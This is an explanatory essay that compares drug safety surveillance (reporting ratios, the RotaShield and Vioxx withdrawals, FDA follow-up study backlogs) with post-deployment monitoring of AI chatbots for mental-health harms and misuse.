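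The PRR compares reports, not patients, so a PRR of 3 does not mean that the drug triples the risk of liver failure. When Evans and colleagues applied their rule to 15 newly marketed drugs, it produced 481 signals over three years. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, and another 13% probably came from the disease that the drug was treating. The other 17%, or about 80 signals, needed more work. Signals that come from the disease are a persistent problem for the method because, for example, people who take an antidepressant are more likely than others to have suicidal thoughts, whatever the drug does.

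### How much goes unreported

Most reactions never reach the database. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries that found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Even severe reactions can go largely unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that found 674 episodes over six years of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction that destroys the skin. The national monitoring programme had received reports of 4% of them. At one Australian hospital, by contrast, staff had reported about 72% of severe skin reactions, so reporting depends heavily on local habits.

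Doctors report the reactions that strike them as odd, so spontaneous reporting is good at finding some harms and nearly useless for others. If doctors overlooked every kind of reaction equally often, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would hardly change, because the missing reports would cancel out.

### RotaShield, a success

RotaShield was the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The United States licensed it on 31 August 1998. Trials of RotaShield and similar vaccines had already hinted at a risk of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed it, compared with one of 4,633 in the control groups, according to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a report from the CDC, the US public health agency. The vaccinated group was about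 twice as large, so even if the vaccines had no effect on the risk, at least five of the six cases would occur in it nearly 40% of the time.

The trials could not settle whether the rotavirus vaccine caused intussusception, so the authorities prepared to watch for it. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the package insert listed it as a possible reaction, official advisers asked for monitoring, and VAERS, the national database of vaccine reports, got a search term for it.

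By late May 1999 VAERS had nine reports of intussusception, and the CDC opened an investigation. By 7 July it had 15. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and the background rate was 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year, so the CDC expected 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose by chance alone. VAERS had only 12 cases that began within that week, but the CDC knew that many cases were never reported, so the true number could be far higher. The timing was also suspicious, because 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, and 13 after the first dose of three. But the timing wasn't proof, since parents and doctors are more likely to report an illness that comes soon after a vaccination.

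The CDC then turned to places where researchers could find every case, reported or not. At a large health provider in northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infants a year, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. The higher rate was based on a single case. Minnesota had a similar rate, based on three cases. CDC officials acknowledged that the evidence was inconclusive, but all three sources, though weak, suggested an increased risk, and in July they recommended postponing vaccination until November. Waiting did little harm to American infants because the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

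Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001) confirmed the link in a larger study, *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, which compared 429 infants who had had the obstruction with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age, born at the same hospitals. They found that the odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after a first dose, and estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, less than 14 months after it was licensed.

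Whether withdrawing the vaccine was right depended on the country. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* explains that American advisers believed rehydration could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus. The disease killed about 20 children a year in the United States, but an estimated 600,000 worldwide.

### What the next vaccine had to prove

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and now had to show before licensing that it did not cause the same harm. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial, which enrolled about 70,000 infants in 11 countries and gave half of them a placebo. Merck had planned to enroll at least 60,000 and to add batches of 10,000 if the result was still unclear. Staff contacted every family 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and a safety board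 compared the cases in the two groups throughout the trial.

Simulations by the trial's designers gave a harmless vaccine a 94% chance of passing, and a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk an 85 to 91% chance of triggering an early stop. RotaTeq passed the trial. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases of intussusception among vaccinated infants and five in the placebo group within 42 days of a dose.

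Even this trial was too small to detect very rare harms. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that studies after licensing found one or two extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants in some countries, for both RotaTeq and a rival vaccine. At that rate, the 34,000 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial would have had less than one extra case.

RotaShield's harm was unusually easy to detect. Intussusception affects only one infant in 2,000 to 3,000, an X-ray can confirm it, and it came within days of a dose whose date the doctor had recorded. People were also looking for it from the first day.

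### When a common illness doubles

Suppose two drugs each have a million users. One causes a rare skin disease, and the other doubles the rate of heart attacks. The figures below are invented but consistent with what is known about reporting. Doctors report 6% of the skin cases but only 0.1% of the heart attacks, because a heart attack in an older patient is not surprising. Each drug has 2,000 reports in total.

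| Per million users in a year | Skin disease | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cases without the drug | 1 | 10,000 |
| Cases with the drug | 101 | 20,000 |
| Extra cases | 100 | 10,000 |
| Reports | 6 | 20 |
| Share of the drug's reports | 0.3% | 1% |
| Share of reports for all other drugs | 0.01% | 1% |
| PRR | 30 | 1 |

The second drug does a hundred times as much harm but produces no signal. Individual doctors could not detect the harm by being more alert. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would expect one heart attack among them each year instead of the usual one every two years, and more than a third of such doctors would see none in the first year.

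Health records would reveal the problem quickly. They would show about 2,000 heart attacks among 100,000 users instead of 1,000, even if no doctor suspected the drug. This is the main reason for active surveillance systems like the FDA's Sentinel. Sentinel has relied mostly on insurance claims, and *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* describes work to link them to electronic health records, which contain more clinical detail. Unlike spontaneous reports, such records can provide realistic rates, because they include the patients who took the drug and stayed well.

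A rate still needs a fair comparison, since people who take a painkiller every day are often older and sicker than people who don't. One solution is to compare each patient with themselves at another time. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) did this with British doctors' records and concluded that the records could have revealed Vioxx's danger to the heart within two years of its launch, though the researchers already knew which harm to look for.

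### The background rate for chatbots

The worry about chatbots and mental health resembles the heart attack example much more than the RotaShield one. Crises such as psychosis and suicidal thinking were common long before chatbots, they have many causes, and they may build up over months.

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Çelebi (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* that the suicide figure therefore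 amounted to over a million people a week. The psychosis figure amounts to about 560,000.

Those are large numbers of people in trouble, but they have three possible explanations. ChatGPT may be making some of its users ill. It may have no effect, but have so many users that a great many are in crisis in any week. Or it may be helping, and more of them would be in crisis without it. To tell which is right, we would need to know how many of the same people would have shown the same signs in a week without the chatbot, and nobody knows that rate. Ordinary health surveys don't provide it, because what people tell an interviewer about the past year is not comparable with what they type to a chatbot in a week.

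The shares are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and when real cases are very rare, false alarms strongly affect the share. Suppose 500 of a million users are in crisis. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else will flag 400 people correctly and 300 by mistake, for a share of 0.07%. If a small change to the detector doubles the false alarms, the share rises to 0.1% even though nobody's health has changed. OpenAI warned that future measurements might not be comparable with these.

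Outside the company, harm is hard to detect because so many people use chatbots. About half of American adults and 64% of teenagers do, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). If chatbots were harmless and their users otherwise typical, about 500 of every 1,000 adults admitted to hospital with psychosis would be users. If chatbots doubled the risk, the number would be about 667. A psychiatrist with six such patients would expect to see four users instead of three. Timing, which helped with RotaShield, would not help here because daily users will have talked to a chatbot within a day of anything that happens to them.

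A psychiatrist's case report or a lawsuit can show that a chatbot said something dangerous to a person who then came to harm, but not how often that happens or how many of those people would have come to harm anyway. *Digital Adverse Events*, a preprint on chatbots and mental health, objects to the label "AI-induced psychosis" because it implies a causal link that the evidence doesn't support. The evidence is also insufficient to rule the link out.

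A host could do better by giving each new version to a random half of its users first and counting the signs of crisis in both halves. Because the same detector would examine both groups, many of its errors would cancel out. A drug company can also randomise patients after approval, but only by setting up a trial. The host's test would reveal a new version that was worse than the last, but detecting a harm that both versions did equally would require a comparison with people who use no chatbot.

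### What a provider's logs contain

A drug report may contain little beyond its four required fields, but the log of a hosted model can hold the full text of each conversation, with the date and the exact model version. The log also covers conversations in which nothing went wrong, so the provider can calculate how often problems occur. It includes near misses, which drug reports rarely mention. If someone suspects a new kind of harm, the provider can search for it in any old conversations it has kept.

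| | Spontaneous reports | Health records | Provider's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people used the product | No | Yes, among patients covered | Yes, by account |
| Details of use | The drug, sometimes the dose | Prescriptions | Full conversations, if kept |
| What happened to the person | The suspected reaction | Diagnoses and treatment | Only what the user mentions |
| People who didn't use it | No | Yes | No |

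Logs are therefore a very good record of what the model did. For example, OpenAI estimated in its October post that an update had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80% across several kinds of mental health conversation. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult cases judged that it gave 39 to 52% fewer undesired answers. OpenAI also added two of the subjects, emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for future models. These results are useful, but they measure replies, and the logs don't show whether fewer users ended up in hospital.

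The largest gap is harm that happens outside the conversation. A user who follows bad advice may never mention the result, and a user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to a competitor or died. Even simpler medical AI systems have this problem. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, treat monitoring as a statistical test of whether a model performs worse than it did before release. They point out that testing a model that predicts a diagnosis or a risk requires knowing what was really wrong with the patients, which is often learned late, expensive to find out or unavailable. Slow harms are even harder to detect. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, give the examples of dependence on a chatbot and loss of skills, which build up over months while each reply may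 look fine.

Other users hide what they are doing. A criminal can split a task into innocent-looking pieces, spread them over several accounts, or use a different company's model for each. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI systems in use. Companies already had the basic technology for 15 of them. But Ansari found that this readiness assumed a cooperative company and a user of low or medium skill, and that no method was adequate against a company backed by a state's resources. Detected misuse may therefore fall because there is less misuse, or because the remaining criminals are better at hiding it.

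Privacy also limits what monitors can learn from logs. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, partly because they expect no one to read them. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, suggest that researchers rely on conversations users donate, or on methods that analyse data without identifying anyone. But donors are unlikely to be typical, and someone in a crisis or planning a crime has particular reason not to donate.

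Many people never deal with the model's developer because they use another company's application, which sends their messages to the model. Stein and colleagues give the example of Duolingo Max, a language app that runs on GPT-4. The application's owner knows what the app is for and may know who its users are. The company hosting the model processes the same text, but its customers expect confidentiality, and it may see only a stream of requests from one business account. If a user is harmed, a hospital or the police may have the only record of it.

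### Proposals for reporting AI incidents

So far, most public evidence of harm from AI comes from the press. The OECD's *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits* (2026), for example, is an entry in a database that classifies news articles as incidents or hazards. Williams and Scurrell cite counts from Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, but they consider these severe underestimates. The trend is also hard to interpret, because AI use and journalists' interest in it were both growing, and the incident rate can't be calculated without the number of users.

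Several groups want something closer to the drug system. In April 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) asked Congress to require continuous safety monitoring and adverse event reports for chatbots, according to MedCity News (2026). The AMA did not offer this as a replacement for review. Its *AI chatbots and mental health* also calls for a ban on chatbots diagnosing or treating mental illness, which MedCity News says would apply unless they had been through the appropriate regulatory review. Researchers writing for Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, want chatbot developers to report on their safety procedures and give outsiders technical access to the models the public uses. They also want a trusted third party to evaluate the models used for mental health.

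Stein and colleagues propose that governments build up reporting in steps. They could begin cheaply by collecting cases from public sources, then add an ombudsman for citizens' complaints and require companies to report major incidents, as the EU's AI Act already does for some systems. Governments would also ask companies how many people use each model, in which industries and for what purposes. Companies may resist because competitors could learn a lot from those figures, but nobody outside the companies can calculate incident rates without them.

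The drug evidence suggests that a reporting system of this kind would work well for harms like RotaShield's. In 2021, for example, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Anyone can recognise that as the product's fault, and a handful of reports would be enough to act on. If each report named the model and its version, a regulator could also calculate a PRR for each model and see, for instance, that self-harm made up an unusually large share of the complaints about one model.

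Incident reporting would be poor at detecting a moderate rise in depression or psychosis among users, because few people would think to report it. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would also be less useful for chatbots than for drugs. It makes a harmful drug stand out by comparing it with thousands of unrelated medicines in the same database, but a database of chatbot incidents contains only other chatbots for comparison. If all of them did the same harm to the same degree, each would have a PRR of 1, which indicates no excess of reports.

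To find a harm like that, researchers would need a chatbot equivalent of Sentinel, linking chatbot use to people's health and including people who don't use chatbots. Stein and colleagues argue for connecting usage data with data on harm, and think governments are best placed to arrange it. Linking the data is a familiar technical problem in medicine, but consent is harder, because a chatbot log may contain the most private things a person has ever written, while an insurance claim contains a few codes.

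## Vioxx: five years from approval to withdrawal

Vioxx, a painkiller made by the American company Merck, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common that few doctors thought to blame the drug. About 80 million people took it between May 1999 and September 2004.

Merck designed Vioxx to relieve pain with less harm to the stomach. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but blocking COX-1 removes some of the stomach's protection. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) cites an estimate that the resulting ulcers and bleeding killed 16,500 Americans a year. Rofecoxib, the active ingredient of Vioxx, blocks only COX-2. But COX-2 also helps to make a substance that discourages blood clots, while COX-1 helps to make one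 that promotes them, so blocking COX-2 alone could make clots more likely.

The FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib) on 20 May 1999. Eight trials in 5,435 patients with osteoarthritis had found that clots were about as common with Vioxx as with a placebo or older painkillers.

### VIGOR

Merck was already running a larger trial, VIGOR, which had begun enrolling patients in January 1999. Bombardier and colleagues randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. Patients on rofecoxib took 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. The trial excluded anyone who needed aspirin or had recently had a heart attack or stroke.

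| Result | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious stomach complications per 100 patient-years | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.8) |
| Heart attacks behind the published percentages | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| Heart attacks, full count | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |

On the full count, 1,000 patients who took Vioxx for a year instead of naproxen would have had about eight fewer serious stomach complications and about six more heart attacks.

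The published paper made that trade hard to see. It gave heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4% with rofecoxib and 0.1% with naproxen, and described the difference as a reduction with naproxen. It also left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), wrote in *Expression of Concern* that they had long believed the authors learned of these cases too late to include them. Then a memo from the Vioxx lawsuits showed that at least two authors had known about them four and a half months before publication. Someone had also deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before the authors first submitted it.

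### The argument about naproxen

Merck's explanation was that naproxen prevents heart attacks, as aspirin does, by making blood less likely to clot. This was a reasonable idea, and VIGOR's designers had set up independent committees to assess heart problems because they already suspected that the older painkillers might prevent some. But with no placebo group, the trial could not show whether naproxen was protecting patients or rofecoxib was harming them.

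The size of the difference should have made people doubt the explanation. If rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to produce a ratio of 20 to 4, and 40% even at the low end of the statistical range. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) later combined 11 observational studies of naproxen and put the reduction at about 14%. Studies funded by Merck tended to find more protection. The 14% figure wasn't available in 2000, since all but one of the 11 studies came out in 2002 or later, but there was no good evidence for 80% at the time either.

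The explanation mattered a great deal to Merck and to patients choosing between Vioxx and ibuprofen, but hardly at all to patients choosing between Vioxx and naproxen, because the risk of a heart attack was lower on naproxen either way.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so Mukherjee and two co-authors (2001) compared its heart attack rates with those of placebo patients in four aspirin trials. Merck relied instead on an analysis of 23 of its own trials, with more than 28,000 patients, which found no significant increase in risk compared with a placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. That analysis counted heart attacks together with strokes and deaths from several causes, which Jüni and colleagues think diluted the effect. In their own data, rofecoxib raised the heart attack rate to 2.24 times that of the comparison groups but didn't change the stroke rate, so the combined rate was only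 1.55 times as high.

In April 2002 the FDA had Merck add a precaution about heart risks to the label. American doctors wrote 25.4 million Vioxx prescriptions in 2001 and still wrote 19.8 million in 2003.

### APPROVe

Merck's APPROVe trial, which ended the dispute, was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented polyps in the large bowel, some of which turn into cancer. It compared 25 mg of rofecoxib a day with a placebo in 2,586 people who had already had a polyp removed and were due to be treated for three years. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports the confirmed clotting events, mostly heart attacks and strokes.

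| Period | Events on rofecoxib (per 100 patient-years) | Events on placebo (per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Months 19 to 36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |

On 30 September 2004 Merck stopped the trial, about two months early, and withdrew Vioxx worldwide.

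Merck said the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of use, which would mean that shorter trials could not have found it and that the company was less to blame for missing it. But this claim depends heavily on the placebo group. In the second half of the trial, the event rate rose modestly on rofecoxib, while the placebo rate fell by two-thirds, with only six events. Bresalier and colleagues also chose the 18-month dividing point after seeing the results. Heart failure and related problems had become more common on rofecoxib than on placebo after about five months. In the trials that Jüni and colleagues combined, the risk of a heart attack was about the same in those shorter than six months as in longer ones, though neither set of trials was large enough to be conclusive.

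The danger may also have continued after patients stopped taking the drug. MDedge reports a later analysis that followed patients for at least a year after they stopped treatment. There were 76 clotting events in the rofecoxib group and 46 in the placebo group.

### When the danger could have come to light

Several teams have reanalyzed the data available at the time to find out when the harm could have been detected. Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials in the order their results became available. Before VIGOR, the trials included 5,193 patients and 16 heart attacks, with no sign of a difference. By the end of 2000, they included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and rofecoxib more than doubled the risk. But VIGOR supplied 24 of those 52 heart attacks, and the few comparisons with a placebo showed almost no difference. Someone who believed that naproxen protected against heart attacks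 could still have defended that view.

Placebo-controlled trials could test whether rofecoxib (Vioxx) itself raised the risk of clotting. Joseph Ross and colleagues combined all 30 such trials that Merck had conducted, published and unpublished, with 20,152 patients in total (Medical Xpress, 2009). In the 21 trials finished by December 2000, patients on rofecoxib had 2.18 times the rate of clotting events or death of patients on placebo. HealthDay reports that the ratio fell to 1.35 with data up to June 2001, then rose to 1.43 by September 2004. The first figure was therefore probably too high, but the later ones still pointed to harm. Only Merck held all the data.

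Other teams used ordinary health records. In *The Tell-Tale Heart*, Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) counted monthly heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals and added up the deviations from the 1997–98 average. They set an alarm to go off by chance about once in 50 months. It went off in January 2000, eight months after Vioxx's launch. A lasting rise began that November and ended a month after the withdrawal.

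Heart attack admissions were 18.5% higher while Vioxx was on sale, but that rise is too large for the drug alone to explain. Almost a million Americans are hospitalized with heart attacks each year, so the same rise nationwide would mean about 150,000 extra cases a year, more than most estimates of the total Vioxx caused in all its years on the American market. Celecoxib, a similar painkiller launched a few months earlier, may have contributed, but much of the increase probably had other causes.

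*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) used seven databases covering 30 million people in four European countries to compare the rate of heart attacks while people were taking rofecoxib with the rate while they were not. By the third quarter of 2000, the rate on the drug was 4.5 times the rate off it, though the ratio later settled at around 2. The method did not correct for the poorer health of people who take painkillers. The researchers also estimate that gaining access to the data could have delayed the result by up to a year.

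Moslemzadeh and colleagues dealt with that problem by comparing patients with themselves. They took about 3,200 British patients who had used rofecoxib and later had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, and checked whether each patient was on the drug in the three months before the event and in earlier three-month periods. This gave a clear result two years after the launch. A more traditional comparison, with other rofecoxib users of the same age and sex at the same medical practice, took three years. In a Danish study they cite, comparing patients with themselves gave a signal after 18 months, while a conventional design took three and a half years.

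Comparing patients with themselves can overstate a drug's risk when its use is growing, because patients are more likely to be taking it in a recent period than in an earlier one, even if the drug is harmless. British use was probably growing fast in the first two years, so the early estimate of nearly four times the risk is likely to be too high. The estimate for the whole five years was 1.83 times.

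| Evidence | Earliest signal | Risk compared with no rofecoxib or another treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston hospital admissions | January 2000 | 9% more admissions than expected |
| European health records | Third quarter of 2000 | 4.5 times |
| Jüni and colleagues' combined trials | During 2000 | 2.3 times by the end of the year |
| Merck's placebo trials | December 2000 | 2.2 times |
| British records, patients compared with themselves | May 2001 | 3.9 times |
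| British records, patients compared with others | May 2002 | 1.5 times |
| Spontaneous reports to the WHO | Last quarter of 2004 | Reports give no rate |

All these researchers knew which drug and which illness to examine. A team monitoring hundreds of drugs for hundreds of illnesses in 2000 would also have had many false alarms to investigate. But after VIGOR, researchers knew which illness to look for, and the records could have helped to test Merck's explanation within a year or two.

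### How many people Vioxx harmed

The highest estimate comes from multiplying the excess risk in the APPROVe trial by the number of users. In that trial, 3.6% of patients on rofecoxib had a clotting event, compared with 2.0% on placebo, or 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients. At that rate, 80 million users would have had the 1.3 million extra cases worldwide that Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention as a possibility. This figure is almost certainly far too high. Patients in APPROVe took the drug for 2.4 years on average, so the estimate assumes about 190 million patient-years of use. Brownstein and colleagues list a total of 107 million American prescriptions, which would add up to only 9 million patient-years if each lasted a month.

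The best-known US estimate of the harm from Vioxx comes from a team led by David Graham. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (McHenry, 2010) reports the team's estimate as up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, of which 40,000 to 60,000 were fatal.

Much of the uncertainty comes from who was taking the drug. Patients in the trials that Jüni and colleagues combined were unusually healthy, with 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years in the comparison groups. Among rofecoxib users in Tennessee's public insurance programme for people on low incomes, more than 40% had a history of heart disease, and the heart attack rate was eight times higher. If the drug multiplies everyone's risk by the same amount, it causes eight times as many heart attacks per patient-year among the Tennessee patients. The table applies three rates to the 9 million American patient-years.

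| Assumption about users | Extra cases in the United States |
|---|---|
| As healthy as the patients in Jüni and colleagues' trials | 16,000 heart attacks |
| Same extra risk as in APPROVe | 64,000 clotting events |
| As ill as the Tennessee patients | 127,000 heart attacks |

These figures are rough, but they show how Graham's team could reach 120,000 without assuming that the drug had an extreme effect. Vioxx probably caused tens of thousands of extra heart attacks. The number of deaths is much less certain. APPROVe had ten deaths in each group, and Jüni and colleagues did not find more cardiovascular deaths on Vioxx in the trials they combined. Those trials were too small to rule out a large increase, but an estimate of 40,000 deaths depends on the assumption that heart attacks caused by Vioxx were about as deadly as any others.

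### Where the delay came from

The trials before approval were too small and too short. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a trial with two equal groups needs this many heart attacks in total:

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 2)² ≈ 65

If heart attacks were as rare as they were among the trial patients, and the drug doubled the rate, it would take about 30,000 patient-years to record 65 of them. At the Tennessee rate, it would take fewer than 4,000. By choosing healthy patients, Merck protected high-risk people during the trials but made the danger much harder to find before such people began taking the drug.

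More time would also have helped. Merck was already running the VIGOR trial when the FDA approved Vioxx, and the results were available about a year later. If the FDA had waited for them, it would have seen the heart attacks before the drug went on sale. But patients prone to ulcers, who did benefit from Vioxx, would have gone without it for that year.

Spontaneous reports did not make up for the weak trials. Patadia and colleagues found no reports of heart attacks on rofecoxib in the WHO's international database until the last quarter of 2003. The reports did not amount to a signal until the last quarter of 2004, when Vioxx was already off the market. Of the 2,422 such reports the database eventually held, 93% concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal. Doctors and patients had seen these cases but connected them with Vioxx only once it was in the news. Lawsuits may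 also have prompted some reports. This goes beyond ordinary under-reporting, because the reports arrived in large numbers only after the drug had been withdrawn.

The longest delay came after the VIGOR trial. Merck and the FDA had the results by June 2000, but Vioxx stayed on sale for over four more years. Three-quarters of all American prescriptions for the drug date from 2001 or later.

Merck argued in its defence that observational studies could mislead and that only randomised trials could settle whether Vioxx harmed the heart. This argument had some merit, since the observational studies disagreed. One Canadian study found no extra heart attacks among new users, and another found more only at high doses. Merck also acted at once when a placebo trial showed harm. But El-Malah, Gineinah and colleagues (2022) point out in *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* that the company never began a trial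 designed to measure the risk to the heart. The placebo trial that showed harm was a study of polyps. Meanwhile, Merck was spending about $100 million a year advertising the drug to the public.

Merck also controlled much of what others could learn about Vioxx. The published report of another Merck trial, ADVANTAGE, left out the deaths of some participants. Its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, later said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and had written the first draft of the report. He said he had relied on the heart data the company gave him. Coca and colleagues describe emails, uncovered by the *Wall Street Journal*, showing that some Merck executives knew of the danger. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle the lawsuits, without admitting fault.

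The FDA has a better excuse for its part in the delay. It had limited power over drugs already on sale until Congress strengthened the law in 2007, and the evidence before APPROVe was mixed. It also published VIGOR's full data in 2001, and the journal's editors first learned of the three missing heart attacks from that release. Still, it had VIGOR's results for almost two years before the label changed. El-Malah and colleagues report that critics faulted it for not requiring a heart trial or stopping the advertising. Jüni and colleagues argue that regulators should have kept a running total of the trial results. The FDA could have done this without a new law, using files it already had.

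### Vioxx among other withdrawals

Vioxx did not stay on sale for long compared with other withdrawn drugs. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that companies or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013.

| Median time | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| From launch to the first report of harm | 8 years | 4 years |
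| From the first report to the first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| From launch to the first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Vioxx was on the market for a little over five years, about half the typical time to withdrawal for drugs launched after 1960. Strong evidence of harm appeared within about a year, but the drug was withdrawn more than four years after that, longer than the median delay of three years.

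The evidence against Vioxx was also unusually good. The best evidence available was case reports for 71% of the withdrawn drugs and a randomised trial for only 6%. Case reports work well for detecting liver damage, the most common reason for withdrawal, but drugs that raise the rate of a common illness may never appear on a list of withdrawn drugs.

Part of the apparent improvement since 1960 comes from how the study counts drugs. It could include a drug launched in 2000 only if the drug was withdrawn by 2013, so slow withdrawals of recent drugs are missing. A first report is often only a suspicion, so some of the time until withdrawal is needed to investigate it. But Onakpoya and colleagues found that drugs whose harms came to light sooner were not withdrawn any sooner after the first report, so better detection alone does not make companies and regulators act faster.

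### What a hosted AI service would avoid

The provider of a popular hosted model can easily observe enough users to overcome the problem of small trials. The 30,000 patient-years needed to detect a doubled risk of heart attack equal one week of use by 1.6 million people, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. But having more users does not make a harm that takes months to develop appear any sooner. If Merck was right that the risk rose only after 18 months of use, even a billion patients would not have revealed the danger in the first year.

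Detecting a rise in an illness as common as heart attacks would still have required linked health records like those the European researchers used, because heart attacks happen outside the conversations that logs record.

The ability to withdraw a product as quickly as an AI provider can switch off a model would have helped least with Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug on the day it stopped APPROVe. Removing every tablet that same day would have spared patients at most the last few weeks of exposure, after more than five years of sales. The rest of the time went on gathering evidence and arguing about what it meant, while Merck, which held most of the data, earned up to $2.5 billion a year from the drug. An AI provider that finds a worrying pattern in its own logs is in much the same position. It can remove the model within hours, but it can also find an innocent explanation, as Merck did with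 naproxen, and keep the model running while outsiders wait for data that only the provider has.

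## Whether promised follow-up gets done

Monitoring after release can replace part of a review only if somebody does the work that the review postponed. Drug companies and AI developers have reasons to delay that work. For example, nobody made Merck run a trial of Vioxx's risk to the heart.

### Why the incentive weakens after approval

Suppose a drug would earn its maker $500 million a year, and a planned trial has a 20% chance of finding a harm serious enough to keep it off the market. If the trial must be finished before approval, the company earns nothing until then, so each year of delay costs it an expected $400 million (80% of $500 million). If the same trial is run after approval, the company earns the money in the meantime. A clean result would add little to sales and a bad one would end them, so each year of delay is worth an expected $100 million to the company (20% of $500 million),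 which gives it a reason to finish the trial slowly.

Lawsuits create the opposite incentive. Merck's $4.85 billion settlement over Vioxx equaled about two years of the drug's peak sales. But patients usually sue years after the harm and need evidence that the drug caused it, which an unfinished trial does not provide.

Trials also become harder to run. A patient who can get a drug from a pharmacy has little reason to join a study with a 50% chance of a placebo, so even a willing company may struggle to recruit.

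The host of an AI model has somewhat better incentives. It can monitor its model cheaply, and it wants to find the faults that annoy its customers. It has less to gain from finding harm to other people, because such a discovery leads to repairs, bad publicity and perhaps a delay to the next launch.

### Voluntary commitments and required studies

In American law, a postmarketing requirement is a phase IV study that a company must do, and a postmarketing commitment is one that it has only promised in writing. Before 2007, the FDA could require some studies, such as trials in children and trials to confirm the benefit of certain drugs it had approved early. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 added a general power to require studies of serious risks, whether known, suspected or only possible.

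Congress also told the FDA to review every year the whole backlog of previously promised studies that were still open, decide which ones to revise or drop, and give the others start dates and estimated completion dates, according to an FDA report on that backlog.

The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* gives the status of follow-up studies as of 30 September 2024. The last column combines studies that were behind their original schedule with the few that had ended early without a final report.

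| Type of study | Open | Off schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety studies required under the 2007 law | 885 | 218 (25%) |
| Required studies in children | 620 | 252 (41%) |
| Required trials to confirm an accelerated approval | 113 | 19 (17%) |
| Required studies of drugs approved on animal evidence | 18 | 0 |
| All required studies | 1,636 | 489 (30%) |
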